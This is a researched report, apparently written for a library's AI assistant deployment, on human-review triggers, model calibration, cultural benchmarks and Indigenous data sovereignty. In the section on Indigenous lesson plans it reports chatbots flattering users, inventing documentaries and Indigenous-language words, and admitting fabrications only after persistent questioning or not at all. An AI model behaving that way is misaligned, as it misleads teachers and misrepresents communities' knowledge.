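Case-by-case deferral also requires very precise confidence scores when errors are expensive. With the library's medication figures, the assistant should answer alone only when it is at least 99.3% sure, because the reviewer leaves errors in 0.5% of cases and, at $5,000 per error, the $12 review costs as much as an additional 0.24% chance of error. Few deployers could verify that answers scored at 99.3% are correct 99.3% of the time.

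*The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) notes that Chow's rule assumes complete knowledge of the probabilities, which real problems seldom offer. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule is no longer optimal when the probability estimates contain errors, and proposes different thresholds for different classes. A category trigger is an extreme case of this, in which the threshold for one class is so high that no answer meets it.

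Confidence-based escalation has mixed results in practice. *LLM Performance Predictors* compared several ways of deciding which moderation decisions to escalate. With GPT-4o-mini on English text, the best standard confidence measure had an expected cost of $132, compared with $127 for never escalating. A small second model, trained to combine several signs of uncertainty, cut the cost to $38 and sent 148 items to people instead of 331. But on short videos with Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, even the trained version cost $45, compared with $42 for never escalating. A deployer should therefore compare any confidence rule with never escalating, as well as with other confidence rules. The second model also needed hundreds to thousands of labelled decisions, which a new library assistant, unlike a busy moderation service, doesn't have.

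Newer methods can hand a task to a human before the answer is complete. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) treats escalation as a stopping problem, in which an AI agent decides at each step whether to hand over or continue. This could save time on a draft that would fail anyway, but the decision still relies on the model's own signals of uncertainty.

### How reliable is a confidence score?

A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. Most models are overconfident. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2025 and earlier on six sets of English questions. The models reported 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. They were underconfident on the easy sets and most overconfident on the hard ones. When they had to guess a person's age at death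 to within a year, they reported 34.2% confidence and were right 9.6% of the time. This pattern is bad for escalation because a person most needs to see the hard questions.

Frontier models can still be overconfident. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) tested a frontier model on 87 research problems in mathematics. The model estimated its chance of resolving them at 61.7% on average, but resolved only 10.3%. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 frontier models and found that the most accurate was not the best calibrated, and that newer models were not always better than older ones. Two of the models beat the human tester, so good calibration is possible.

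A model's estimates of its own accuracy can also be close on average but far off in particular subjects. In DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's experiments, GPT-5-mini estimated its accuracy at 80%, and the true figure was 78%. But it underestimated its accuracy by 38 points in one group of loan decisions and overestimated it by 27 points in one group of moderation decisions. A single threshold for the whole service would have sent people many loans they didn't need to see and let through comments they needed to see.

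If a model is merely too confident, the deployer can correct the scale, for example by treating 62% as 10% when answers marked 62% are right 10% of the time. That doesn't help if the model also ranks its answers badly, giving wrong ones as much confidence as right ones. Researchers measure ranking by the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The mathematics model scored 0.714, which is useful. In *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026), Grimbly found an average of 0.82 for seven open models on exam questions in English, but only 0.60 on the same questions in 16 African languages. The models could have answered only 7.6% of the African-language questions without exceeding their English error rate, and correcting the scale didn't raise that share. These models were fairly small, with at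 most 32 billion parameters, and larger ones probably do better. Part of the gap may also be because the questions are harder for the models in those languages.

*Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (Du, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found a milder version of the problem in 25 open models that developers had trained to output a probability for each option. Outside English, confidence fell only about half as much as accuracy. A threshold that gave 95% accuracy in English gave 90% in Tamil, so the share of errors among accepted answers doubled. Setting a new threshold for each language could restore the 95%, but this required labelled examples in that language and reduced the share of Tamil questions that the models could answer alone from 80% to 60%.

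*Does System One Transfer?* (2026) predicted the same overconfidence in Indonesian regional languages, but found that the model lowered its confidence roughly in step with its accuracy. Even so, a confidence threshold removed fewer errors per question withheld than it did in standard Indonesian, because the model's confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones less reliably.

The most relevant result for the funeral song is from *MSQA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which tested 21 models on local history, customs and beliefs in 11 languages. Most of the models were right only 20–50% of the time even when they reported more than 90% confidence. A library that escalated only low-confidence answers on such subjects would let many wrong ones through.

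### A fixed list against a learned rule

If confidence is so unreliable, perhaps a system could learn from past cases what to send to people. *When Should Humans Step In?* (Tan, Sagan and colleagues, 2026) tested this on peer review, using 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference. An AI model scored each paper on ten aspects, such as the rigour of its claims, its originality and its clarity. The researchers then looked for the aspects a human should also judge if there was time for only a few. They measured success by how closely a statistical model could predict a paper's average reviewer score from all the AI scores and the chosen human judgements.

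Their rule favours passing an aspect to a human when human judgements on it vary in ways that the AI scores don't predict, and that variation affects the final score. The size of the disagreement doesn't matter by itself. If the AI always scores clarity two points too high, the statistical model can subtract two points, and no human needs to check it.

With GPT-5-mini and the simplest statistical model, predictions from the AI scores alone were off by 0.711 points on average. Human judgements on all ten aspects reduced the error to 0.481, and the AI scores plus human judgements on just three aspects reduced it to 0.475. Results for two other AI models were similar. Choosing the aspects where human and AI would probably disagree most gave clearly worse predictions.

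The rule chose the same three aspects (claims, originality and significance) for every paper, so a fixed list of those three did exactly as well. A more flexible rule that used each paper's AI scores to choose aspects did slightly worse, apparently because there weren't enough data to learn what to do in each situation.

This is only moderately encouraging for anyone who prefers a list. The researchers used an AI model to extract human judgements from existing reviews rather than collecting new ones, and they used those judgements to predict the same reviewers' scores. When they predicted other reviewers' scores instead, three aspects still recovered 89–95% of the available improvement, but that improvement was at most 0.043 points. Ten aspects of a research paper are also far more uniform than the questions a library receives in a day.

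The learned rule never chose ethics, because only 1.6–3.8% of reviews discussed it, and an aspect that hardly ever varies can't improve the average prediction. Tan and colleagues recommend that the responsible body decide in advance which such aspects a human must always judge. Including ethics added one question per paper and barely changed the accuracy. A library that let software learn its categories from past corrections would probably leave out the funeral song for the same reason.

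### When to prefer a category

A fixed category is the better choice for a subject when the deployer has tested the system's confidence scores on it and found them unreliable, or hasn't tested them. The second situation is much more common.

Listing a category is also better than tuning a threshold where harm is rare and severe. Suppose one kind of answer is dangerously wrong once in 10,000 cases. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than that, the library would have to grade about 30,000 answers and find no errors. It can't tune a threshold on failures it has never seen, but it can list the category because a wrong answer about a child's overdose could kill.

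The third reason is accountability. If a visitor complains about an answer on dosing, the library can check its records for a pharmacist's approval. Under a confidence rule, it could show only that the model scored the answer 0.93. A different model might have scored the same answer 0.7, and neither number would mean much to the visitor or a court.

Case-by-case deferral works better than a category when errors are fairly common, do little harm and are easy to grade, and when the subject doesn't help predict them. Catalogue searches are a good candidate. The two methods work well together if the deployer applies the categories first and uses confidence to sort only the remaining questions. If a library let high confidence exempt a question from its medication trigger, it would lose most of the trigger's protection.

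### Narrowing a category

A category can pass the cost test even when most of the questions in it aren't worth reviewing. Suppose the library listed all of medicine, which brings in 400 questions a day. In 100 of them, someone wants advice on their own or a relative's medication, and review prevents $75 of loss per question. The other 300 are general questions, where review prevents only $7.50 each. Review therefore prevents an average loss of about $24 per question, which is above the $12 cost of a review. But reviewing the 300 general questions costs $3,600 a day and prevents only $2,250 of loss. The library should test the two groups separately and list only the questions about personal or family medication.

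That example narrows the category by act, from medicine to advice on a person's medication. The library can also divide the category by audience. A draft that goes to a reference librarian, who will check it before using it, needs less protection than the same text sent straight to a visitor. An assistant on the children's pages may need more. The library can divide by audience only where it knows who is asking, and a visitor's typed claim to be a nurse isn't proof.

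A deployer can often decide where in a process to put the trigger by asking which step can't be undone. A visitor applying for housing benefit can correct a draft, so the library can let the assistant draft freely and hold only the submission for human review. If the library publishes an explanation of the funeral song, deleting the page later won't make readers forget it, so the review has to happen before publication.

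One kind of error may also do far more harm than another. The exemptions for favourable decisions, such as approving an insurance claim, rely on this. At the library, sending someone to a pharmacist unnecessarily wastes an hour, while wrongly reassuring her could put her mother in hospital. The assistant might therefore send referrals at once and hold reassurances for a person to check. But the library should ask a professional which replies are safe to send unchecked, because advice that sounds cautious can be dangerous. For example, telling someone to stop taking warfarin until they've seen a doctor can lead to a stroke.

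Each condition in a trigger is another thing the classifier can get wrong. A trigger for "irreversible advice to an adult that errs towards reassurance" may describe exactly the right cases and still miss half of them in practice. It's usually better to use only the one or two conditions that the software can detect reliably, and accept some unnecessary reviews.

### Losses without a price

Many people will find it absurd or insulting to value a breach of a nation's ceremonial rules at $1,000. *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Risk Mitigation* (2025), a guide from the responsible-business consultancy BSR, gives a principled version of this objection. It follows the UN's guiding principles for business, under which companies should address all their potential impacts on human rights and can't make up for a violation by doing good elsewhere. BSR therefore rejects "risk tolerance", where a company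 accepts a certain amount of risk, and "offsetting", where it lets benefits outweigh harms.

This approach rules out the decision in the general reviewer's row of the table. There, the library would leave errors alone because preventing $10 of harm costs $12, but the people harmed aren't the ones who save the money.

A defender of the test can reply that a deployer puts a price on errors even if it refuses to name one. A library deciding whether to pay $40 a case to cut its error rate by nine percentage points is in effect deciding whether preventing an error is worth $444. Staff and money are limited regardless of principle, and BSR itself accepts that perfect mitigation is impossible and allows companies to address the most severe impacts first.

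The reply is correct, but it doesn't entitle the library to choose the number. Hospital bills give at least a rough idea of what a dosing error costs. Nothing similar exists for the funeral song, and the library would be putting a value on someone else's loss. The most defensible compromise is to let the test add a category to the list, but not let a low score keep one off where the loss is to someone's rights. The arithmetic can still help the library choose between reviewers. Here pH alone is nearly enough to decide, since one reviewer leaves 9% of answers wrong and the other 1%.

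Respecting rights doesn't always mean more review, because holding an answer restricts the visitor's access to information. BSR warns that safeguards can create human rights risks of their own. Where rights conflict, it recommends "counterbalancing", a set of questions modelled on the reasoning of human rights courts. The questions are whether the restriction has a legitimate aim, whether it is necessary to achieve that aim, whether it is the least intrusive option, whether it avoids discrimination, and whether the core of the restricted right can be preserved in another form.

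Suppose the library held every question that mentioned the nation by name for a human to answer. The aim would be legitimate, but the rule would fail the necessity test, because most of those questions have nothing to do with ceremony. It would probably discriminate too, since a member of the nation who asked for the bus times to its cultural centre would wait until morning, while visitors asking about any other museum would get an answer at once. A trigger limited to explanations of ceremonial material does much better on every test. While a visitor waits for an explanation, the assistant can still tell them which office of the nation to ask.

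## How well do models handle underrepresented cultures?

The cost test requires an error rate for each candidate category. A library that gets only a few questions a week about a culture will take a long time to measure one, so it may be tempted to use published test results instead. In those tests, the best current models answer academic questions almost as well in Yoruba as in English, but models from 2025 did much worse on questions about everyday life in places like Morocco. There are hardly any scores for Indigenous protocol, and the few small studies of it had discouraging results.

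### What each kind of test can show

Most cultural tests are multiple choice because software can grade them cheaply. BLEnD, a test from 2024, covers everyday matters such as what time people in a region eat dinner. Each of the four options comes from a different country or region, and the correct one is the answer most local respondents gave. A high score means a model can recognize a culture's usual answer when the other three options are foreign. But a library visitor doesn't supply four options, so the score is weak evidence of whether the model would have come up with the answer itself.

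Implausible wrong options can also make the right answer easy to guess. *The GaoYao Benchmark* (2026) rewrote BLEnD's questions for 16 cultures with more plausible wrong options. GPT-5-chat fell from 78.5% to 70.4%, and the small model Qwen3-8B fell from 78.1% to 57.3%. On the original questions, Qwen3-8B had beaten a model from the same family with nearly thirty times as many parameters, which strongly suggests that it was matching keywords.

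Open answers are closer to what a visitor gets, but they are harder to grade. Researchers can compare them with a list of local people's answers, ask community members to judge them, or have experts write a marking scheme. OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) describes a test that uses an expert marking scheme. For this test, 261 Indian experts wrote 2,278 questions in 12 languages, on subjects from cuisine to religion, and listed what a good answer to each should include or avoid. A model checks answers against these lists. OpenAI kept only the questions that most of its strongest models had failed, so a score on IndQA can't be used as an error rate for ordinary questions. It is better for tracking progress, and OpenAI reports that its models had improved significantly but still had substantial room for improvement.

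*NormAd* (2024) tests social norms by having models judge whether behaviour in a short scene, such as a guest's at dinner, is acceptable in a given country. This can show whether a model can apply a rule of etiquette as well as recall it. But people in the same country disagree about manners, and a test with a single right answer doesn't reflect that. Few tests cover norms at all. *BLEnD-Vis* (2025), which tested 12 image-reading models on everyday life in 16 regions, lists values, norms and social rituals among the topics it leaves out.

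The remaining approach is to ask the same question in two languages. The facts don't change, so a lower score in one language should reflect the model's grasp of that language, but it can also reflect a bad translation. In the first results of *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025), GPT-5 scored 17.6% lower in French than in English, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 15.2% lower. Models have plenty of French text to learn from, so gaps that large are a reason to suspect the test. The paper is about how translation errors and scoring details distort such results.

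### Academic questions in local languages

Global-MMLU contains multiple-choice questions on academic subjects in 42 languages. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* gives each current Claude model's score as a percentage of its score in English. Scores are lowest in Yoruba and Swahili among the fourteen non-English languages it lists.

| Model | Swahili | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.2% | 98.5% |
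| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98.3% | 96.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 96.9% | 93.6% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 94.0% | 87.0% |

The gap has almost gone for the best model, but it is larger than it looks for the weakest. If Haiku 5.5 got 90% of the questions right in English, it would get about 78% right in Yoruba, so its error rate would more than double, from 10% to 22%. A library that chose a cheaper model might therefore need a trigger for Yoruba, even if a library using the best model did not. The scores also come from the highest effort setting, which costs more and takes longer, so a free chat service may well use a lower one.

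The gap was much wider not long ago. In 2024, IrokoBench tested 16 models on human-translated tasks in 17 African languages. *Opportunities and Challenges of Natural Language Processing for Low-Resource Senegalese Languages* (2026) reports that the models did significantly worse in those languages than in English or French. In *Afri-MCQA*, Tonja, Anand and colleagues (2026) reran two of the tasks with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, which still scored 13.4 and 10.5 points lower in African languages than in English. These tests differ too much from Global-MMLU for an exact comparison.

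A good multiple-choice score in Yoruba shows only that a model can read the language, which is easier than writing it. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) tested older models, including Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4.1, on seven tasks. Gemini 2.0 could identify the topic of a text in Swahili, Zulu, Kinyarwanda or Amharic about as well as in English. Translation was harder for all the models because it requires producing the language as well as understanding it.

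Yoruba, at the bottom of Anthropic's table, has about 46 million speakers. More than 98% of African languages are unsupported by existing language models, according to the review of Senegalese languages. A language with a few thousand speakers is unlikely to have a score.

### Everyday life

Questions about how people live are harder for models than translated exams. *SemEval-2026 Task 7* (Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues, 2026) extended BLEnD to 33 language-culture pairs and invited other teams to compete on it. For each of the 17 new pairs, at least five local speakers answered the questions without search engines or language models. On the new material, GPT-4.1 averaged 92.7% on multiple choice and 59.5% on short answers. On questions about Morocco, asked in English in both formats, it scored 84.9% when it could choose from four options and 43.4% when it had to produce the answer.

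GPT-4.1 answered many of the short-answer questions in both the local language and English, so the results also help distinguish poor language skills from poor knowledge of the culture.

| Questions about | In the local language | In English |
|---|---|---|
| France (French) | 78.6% | 67.4% |
| Japan (Japanese) | 66.4% | 54.0% |
| Egypt (Arabic) | 64.6% | 58.2% |
| Basque Country (Basque) | 46.0% | 53.6% |
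| Ireland (Irish) | 41.0% | 60.0% |
| Sri Lanka (Tamil) | 38.6% | 47.4% |
| Morocco (Arabic) | 31.2% | 43.4% |

For Ireland, much of the problem is the language, since the model scores 19 points higher in English. English also helps for Morocco, but the model still gets most of the answers wrong, so it probably doesn't know enough about Moroccan life. Where the local language is French, Japanese or Egyptian Arabic, the model does better in that language than in English, perhaps because the English reference answers are translations of what people originally wrote. A deployer therefore can't assume that working in English is always safer, though it may be for Irish and Basque. One team answered in English and translated the answers back, scoring 48.8% in Irish and 54.6% in Basque, but it had also picked the best model for each place.

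These scores are probably too low. The grading software accepted an answer only if it matched one on the list, after adjusting for things like word endings. When one team had people grade its Persian answers, the scores were 18 points higher than the software's. Strict matching can't easily explain the whole gap in English between Morocco (43.4%) and Singapore (85.2%), but it may explain some of it, because a Moroccan dish can have several English spellings.

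A newer model didn't clearly improve scores. The best team gave GPT-5.2 passages from a knowledge base about each region and averaged 59.5%, the same as plain GPT-4.1. Either the newer model knew little more about these places, or the grading didn't capture its improvement. But teams reached perfect scores on some of the older BLEnD questions, which have been public since 2024. Ousidhoum and colleagues suspect that companies had trained models on those questions, so they consider the new ones a fairer test.

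For the new countries, BLEnD's translators mostly took existing questions and swapped in a different country's name, so a question about "the most common snack for school children in the U.S." became one about Australia. *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026) argues that moving questions in this way distorts them. This method can also miss topics that nobody thought to ask about in the first country. Respondents could at least mark a question as inapplicable to their culture, as a Bulgarian might with one about the Mid-Autumn Festival.

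Tonja and colleagues avoided this problem by having native speakers write everything. Their test has about 7,500 question-answer pairs, based on pictures, in 15 African languages from 12 countries. When given answer options, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 2.4 points lower in the African languages than in English. Every model did much worse without the options, even in English. Some of the smaller open models got almost nothing right when they had to write answers to questions in African languages, and bigger open models, up to 27 billion parameters, did little or no better. Bilingual speakers also judged answers to a sample of 50 questions in each of eight languages, and could accept valid alternatives to the listed answers. Their ratings showed the same pattern, so strict grading doesn't explain the low scores.

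The gap has narrowed a great deal on academic questions, and it may have narrowed on culture as well. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.1 scored 93.0% on MILU, a test of culturally grounded knowledge in ten Indian languages and English. But MILU covers languages with tens of millions of speakers, and neither that score nor the 98.5% in Yoruba shows that the problem is solved. The open-answer results above come from models that have since been replaced, so the 43.4% for Morocco shouldn't be read as a current figure.

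### Lesson plans on Indigenous Australia

Existing tests treat each country or language as one culture. Most of the evidence on how models handle Indigenous peoples within a country comes from researchers who tried the tools and examined their output.

The most detailed example is from Australia, where the national curriculum requires teachers to include Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander histories and cultures. More than half of teachers over 35 say they lack the confidence to do so, and an overworked teacher might well ask a chatbot for help. In *What teachers need to know before using AI for Indigenous education*, Alterator, Maddox and colleagues (2025) tried this with ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot. Their prompts started simple and became more complex, to imitate teachers with different levels of knowledge about Indigenous protocol.

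One prompt was a request for a Welcome to Country, a ceremony in which an elder welcomes visitors to their people's land. A teacher from elsewhere can't perform it, but anyone may give an Acknowledgement of Country, a statement of respect for the land's Traditional Owners. ChatGPT called the request "wonderful" and "respectful", then wrote guidance for an Acknowledgement but kept calling it a Welcome. A teacher who trusted this guidance could have told an assembly she was giving a Welcome, which she had no right to do.

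Copilot explained the difference correctly. Then, without being asked, it added phrases to the Acknowledgement that were supposedly in an Indigenous language but used words that don't exist. When the researchers objected, Copilot removed them without admitting that it had made a serious error.

Another prompt was for a lesson on Indigenous Australians' experiences in the Second World War. One of the tools repeatedly recommended a well-known book about the Stolen Generations, the Indigenous children whom Australian authorities took from their families. The book had nothing to do with the war. ChatGPT also listed documentaries that didn't exist, with titles partly taken from real works on other subjects. When asked about them, it gave detailed advice on how to find them, and said they weren't real only after persistent questioning. One lesson plan included an exercise in which students would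 write from the perspective of an Indigenous person during the war and "emphasise empathy". Alterator and colleagues warn that without a well-informed teacher, this exercise could easily produce racist portrayals in front of Indigenous classmates.

The researchers also asked both tools for a physics lesson with Indigenous perspectives. Both produced racist stereotypes, and ChatGPT proposed comparing Indigenous perspectives with "scientific explanations of flight", which implies that Indigenous people had no science.

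The team judged the outputs using two existing guides for choosing teaching materials, YARNS and the guide from AIATSIS, Australia's national institute for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander studies. Indigenous authors wrote or helped to write both. Their criteria include who made a resource, whether it credits the people whose knowledge it uses, whether it contains sensitive material, and how it represents people. The outputs consistently failed to meet basic requirements for attribution, name the holders of the knowledge or respect its cultural context. According to La Trobe University's *GenAI and teaching Indigenous history*, the main finding of the underlying paper in the *British Journal of Sociology of Education* is that the tools separate Indigenous knowledge from its authors and custodians.

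This is good evidence about the kinds of error to expect, but not about how often they occur, because the article gives no count of prompts or failures. It also names the products but not the model versions. ChatGPT's behaviour evidently varies too, since the article begins by saying it might warn a user that only an elder can deliver a Welcome. Current models have probably improved on some of this, especially when they can search the web for a documentary before recommending it, but they still guess. According to Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 declined closed-book factual questions less often than Mythos 5 did, and gave more wrong answers as well as more right ones. A more accurate model also wouldn't necessarily credit the holders of the knowledge, and failing to credit them was the most consistent fault in the outputs.

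### Invented speakers, books and pictures

In *Generative AI and Australian First Nations Representation*, McMaster, Morrison and colleagues (2026) told chatbots to speak as an Australian First Nations person. They knew the instruction was objectionable and wanted to see how the tools would respond. Using collaborative autoethnography, the four researchers recorded their own reactions to the outputs and then analysed those reactions together. They found the outputs superficial, generalised and culturally insensitive. The chatbots tended to merge many peoples into one stereotyped identity, and often drew on Western narratives rather than First Nations worldviews.

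Four people's reactions aren't enough to estimate an error rate, and other readers might have reacted differently. But a test with an answer key would have missed most of what they noticed, because "speak as a First Nations person" has no correct answer, and a reply could be a caricature even if every sentence in it were factually accurate.

There is little research in this area. *Indigenous Knowledges and Perspectives in the Age of GenAI* (2025) found no peer-reviewed studies on generative AI and Indigenous communities in higher education, so it widened its review criteria to include reports and other unreviewed sources.

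People are also selling inaccurate AI-generated language books. Academica's *How AI impacts Indigenous language learning resources, intellectual property* reports that Laurie McLeod-Shabogesic, who coordinates Anishinaabemowin language work for the Anishinabek Nation in Canada, ordered one from Amazon. The book was "riddled with inaccurate translations" that made it useless to learners. Sellers offer such books under fake author profiles, and they have also exploited Plains Cree, Inuktitut and Yurok. A library could easily buy one, and an assistant that searched the library's collection before answering would then repeat the false translations and cite the book as their source.

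Image generators make similar mistakes. *How AI images are ‘flattening’ Indigenous cultures* (McMullan and Stasiuk, 2025) describes AI-made stock pictures on Adobe's platform that were presented as showing Indigenous Australians but didn't resemble them. Some figures had meaningless body markings, although real markings matter a great deal in many First Nations cultures. Another generator put an elderly First Nations man in a traditional Papuan headdress. An early version of Midjourney produced what looked like African tribespeople when asked for Indigenous Australians. Image generators have changed a lot since then, so these examples are better evidence that such errors can happen than that they are common.

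### Why models get these things wrong

The most obvious cause is a shortage of text. The report on African languages compared GPT-4o's scores in 14 languages with the amount of text in each language in FineWeb, a large collection of web pages used for training. Languages with more text generally had higher scores. Zulu and Hausa came in the middle, and Wolof had the weakest results. The correlation doesn't show that the amount of text alone explains the scores. Better training has evidently made up for some of the shortage, since Fable 5.2 does so well in Yoruba.

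Better training can't teach a model what nobody wrote down. *AI Reflections* (2026), from the University of British Columbia's Indigenous Initiatives, points out that information by and for Indigenous peoples may never reach the internet. Many communities pass on knowledge in person and tie it to a place and to relationships. A model can learn academic vocabulary in Yoruba from other texts and combine it with facts it learned in English, but it has no English source from which to work out the meaning of a funeral song that only a few families know.

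Online text about underrepresented cultures often comes from outsiders. If explorers, officials, anthropologists and journalists wrote most of the available descriptions of First Nations people, that could explain why the chatbots rely on Western narratives. More text of that kind would make a model more fluent without making it more accurate. An outsider may still find the answers convincing because they resemble what she has already read.

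Models also merge distinct peoples. Australia has more than 250 Indigenous languages, each belonging to a particular people and place. McMullan and Stasiuk explain that an image generator learns from captioned pictures, so if the captions use "Aboriginal art" without naming the language group, it cannot learn that two styles belong to different peoples. The same probably happens with text that uses phrases like "Indigenous Australians believe" without naming a particular people. The results are worst for anyone who asks about one people in particular, because the model fills in missing details with material from the others.

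Finally, the people who check the answers often can't see the errors. Teachers who turn to a chatbot because they don't know the protocol can't tell when its answer is wrong, and a beginner can't tell that the translations in a language book are false. Model developers have the same difficulty because their tests contain little that would expose these failures. *Whose Facts Count?* (2026), an audit of popular tests for language models, found almost no oral or community knowledge in them. It describes SimpleQA, a well-known test of short factual questions, as treating English-language archives as the standard of factual knowledge. Companies are under little pressure to fix failures that don't lower any score they follow.

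### Which tasks to review

A low average score doesn't justify flagging every mention of a people, because scores differ widely between tasks. Suppose 50 of the library's daily questions name an Indigenous people, and a qualified reader has graded a sample of drafts for each kind of task.

| Kind of question | Per day | Drafts with an error | Expected errors per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits, events and books on the shelves | 40 | 2% | 0.8 |
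| History and homework | 6 | 10% | 0.6 |
| Translation and protocol | 4 | 50% | 2.0 |
| All | 50 | 6.8% | 3.4 |

By reviewing only the four questions on translation and protocol, the library would cover about 59% of the errors with 8% of the reviews.

Some translation requests are good candidates for a trigger. A visitor who writes in Yoruba can judge whether a Yoruba reply makes sense, but someone who writes in English and asks for an Anishinaabemowin phrase to put on a plaque probably can't, and a mistake may stay on the wall for years. The library could therefore hold any draft containing a language that the visitor hasn't used in the conversation and in which the model has no good test results. Software can check both conditions fairly easily for major languages, but it may fail on small ones. The rule would also have caught Copilot's invented phrases, which appeared in the draft but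 not in the request.

Cultural protocol needs a trigger for human review because errors are about what people are allowed to do, and a visitor is likely to act on the answer. The trigger should cover requests to write or perform something ceremonial, such as a Welcome to Country, but it need not cover questions about what the ceremony is called. If a user asks the system to speak as a member of a people, refusing may be better than sending the request for review, because a reviewer can't do much to improve an impersonation.

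The library can fix some of the failures without passing the topic to a human. It can have software look up every recommended book or film in a catalogue and drop any title that doesn't exist. It can also give the model better material to search. In the BLEnD competition, one team found that letting a model look things up improved its answers on underrepresented cultures such as Ethiopia's, but sometimes made them worse for the United States and Britain. Searching helps only if the source is sound, so a librarian should check who wrote the language books before the assistant can search them.

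As in the cost example, the reviewer has to know the subject. A conscientious librarian who didn't know the protocol could have approved any of the lesson plans.

Published scores are least useful for the groups that the tests leave out. BLEnD's multiple-choice version marks an answer correct if most respondents in a region gave it, so a member of a minority could answer truthfully and be marked wrong. GPT-4.1 scored 90.3% on those questions for Australia, but that score doesn't measure how well it would describe any of the country's First Nations. Ousidhoum and colleagues acknowledge that they define culture by national borders for practical reasons, and that this is narrower than an anthropologist's definition. There is probably no test for the nation whose funeral song is in the library's archive.

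*Whose Facts Count?* recommends asking who wrote a test, which languages it uses, who is harmed if it misleads, and whether members of the affected communities reviewed it before anyone relied on it. The library could also pay a fluent speaker to grade 30 drafts on her own language and customs. If she found errors in 12, the true error rate would almost certainly be above 20%, which would easily justify a trigger at the costs assumed earlier. If she found none, the true rate could still be nearly 10%. A test this small can justify adding a category, but it can't show that the library doesn't need one.

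## What do data sovereignty principles require?

Whether the library may explain the funeral song in its archive depends on who has authority over the song, however well the model scores on cultural tests. Indigenous data sovereignty is the right of Indigenous peoples to govern data about their people, lands and knowledge. Indigenous organisations have written several sets of principles about it, mainly for governments and researchers that hold records. A deployer that wants to follow these principles must work out how they apply to text that a model generates on the spot.

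### Why accuracy isn't enough

The argument for a community's authority over its knowledge is similar to the argument for patient confidentiality, except that the knowledge belongs to a group. A clinic receptionist who tells a stranger a patient's diagnosis does wrong even if the diagnosis is correct. The breach is arguably worse in that case, since a false diagnosis wouldn't reveal the patient's condition.

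*The CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* (Carroll, Garba et al., 2020) quotes the Smithsonian Institution's definition of sensitive content in its museum collections. Such material may be the private domain of particular people or clans, or may require a certain level of knowledge to understand. It may also threaten a community's wellbeing if outsiders see it, or cause offence if misused. Even an accurate explanation could meet all four descriptions.

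In a footnote to *Māori Data Governance Model*, Kukutai, Campbell-Kamariera and colleagues (2023) explain that the narrative and genealogy associated with Hine-Raraunga, who is named in the Māori title of their vision, aren't appropriate for a report that will circulate widely outside the Māori world. They left the material out because of who would read it, not because they doubted it.

The most disputable part of the argument is its claim that a group can hold such a right against outsiders who never agreed to it. Groups commonly control true information, as when companies keep trade secrets and governments classify documents, although facts ordinarily belong to nobody. The claim is strongest for knowledge that a collector obtained in confidence or under pressure, and weakest for facts that any passer-by could have observed. A library can accept the community's authority over the first kind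 without accepting it over the second.

### The main principles

The CARE principles came out of a 2018 workshop in Botswana, and an international network of Indigenous data groups published them in 2019. They complement the FAIR principles, under which scientific data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable so that it can circulate. CARE concerns the people the data describes and the purpose it is used for.

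- *Collective benefit.* Data about a people should help that people to govern itself and to prosper. A library that built a popular feature from the nation's recordings and gave the nation nothing in return would fail this test.
- *Authority to control.* Indigenous peoples set the rules for their data and take part in decisions about data that others hold. The nation therefore decides whether the assistant may explain the song.
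- *Responsibility.* Anyone who works with the data should maintain a respectful relationship with the people it came from and invest in their ability to use it. The University of Cambridge summarises this as a duty to share how the data are used. The library might report to the nation what visitors asked and what the assistant replied.
- *Ethics.* Indigenous peoples' rights and wellbeing come first at every stage, and they assess the benefits and harms themselves. The $1,000 that the library put on a breach of ceremonial rules would be the nation's figure to set or reject.

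OCAP is older and applies only to Canada's First Nations. A committee overseeing a health survey drew it up in 1998. The First Nations Information Governance Centre's *The First Nations Principles of OCAP®* defines its four terms. Ownership means that a community owns its information collectively, as a person owns personal information. Control covers every stage of research and information management. Access means that First Nations can get data about themselves, wherever it is held, and decide who else can get it. Possession is physical control of the data, which makes ownership enforceable.

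Possession is the hardest of the four principles for a chat service to meet. The recording may be on the library's server, its transcript in a search index and fragments in the AI supplier's logs, while the nation has no copy. The access principle matters too, because a trigger that withholds explanations of the song could keep them from the singer's own grandchildren. The assistant can't verify who is typing, so the library should give the nation a copy of the recording and let it decide which members may listen.

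The Māori Data Governance Model is more detailed because it was written for New Zealand's public agencies. It comes from Te Kāhui Raraunga, the operational arm of a group of tribal leaders concerned with data, and has eight *pou* (pillars) that range from staff skills to data classification. It defines Māori data as digital or digitisable information or knowledge that is about, from or connected to Māori. Under the model, agencies should get consent before they use or share this data, and permission from the relevant rights-holder before they make it open to everyone.

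Kukutai and colleagues also argue for collective privacy. A person's genealogy is also their relatives' genealogy, so one person's consent to share it isn't enough. Removing names doesn't solve this, because a small tribe can still be recognisable and the data is still Māori data.

The UN General Assembly adopted the Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples in 2007. Article 31 gives Indigenous peoples the right to maintain, control, protect and develop their cultural heritage, traditional knowledge and cultural expressions, including oral traditions and performing arts. These clearly include the funeral song. Article 11 requires states to provide redress for cultural, intellectual, religious and spiritual property taken without free, prior and informed consent. Consent is free if nobody pressures people into giving it, prior if they give it before the project starts, and informed if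 they understand what they are agreeing to.

Article 31 of the Declaration doesn't mention consent, but Kukutai and colleagues treat consent as the standard for all use of Māori data. This is a reasonable extension, since a people that can't refuse a use of its knowledge doesn't control that knowledge. Deployers should still know that it is an interpretation.

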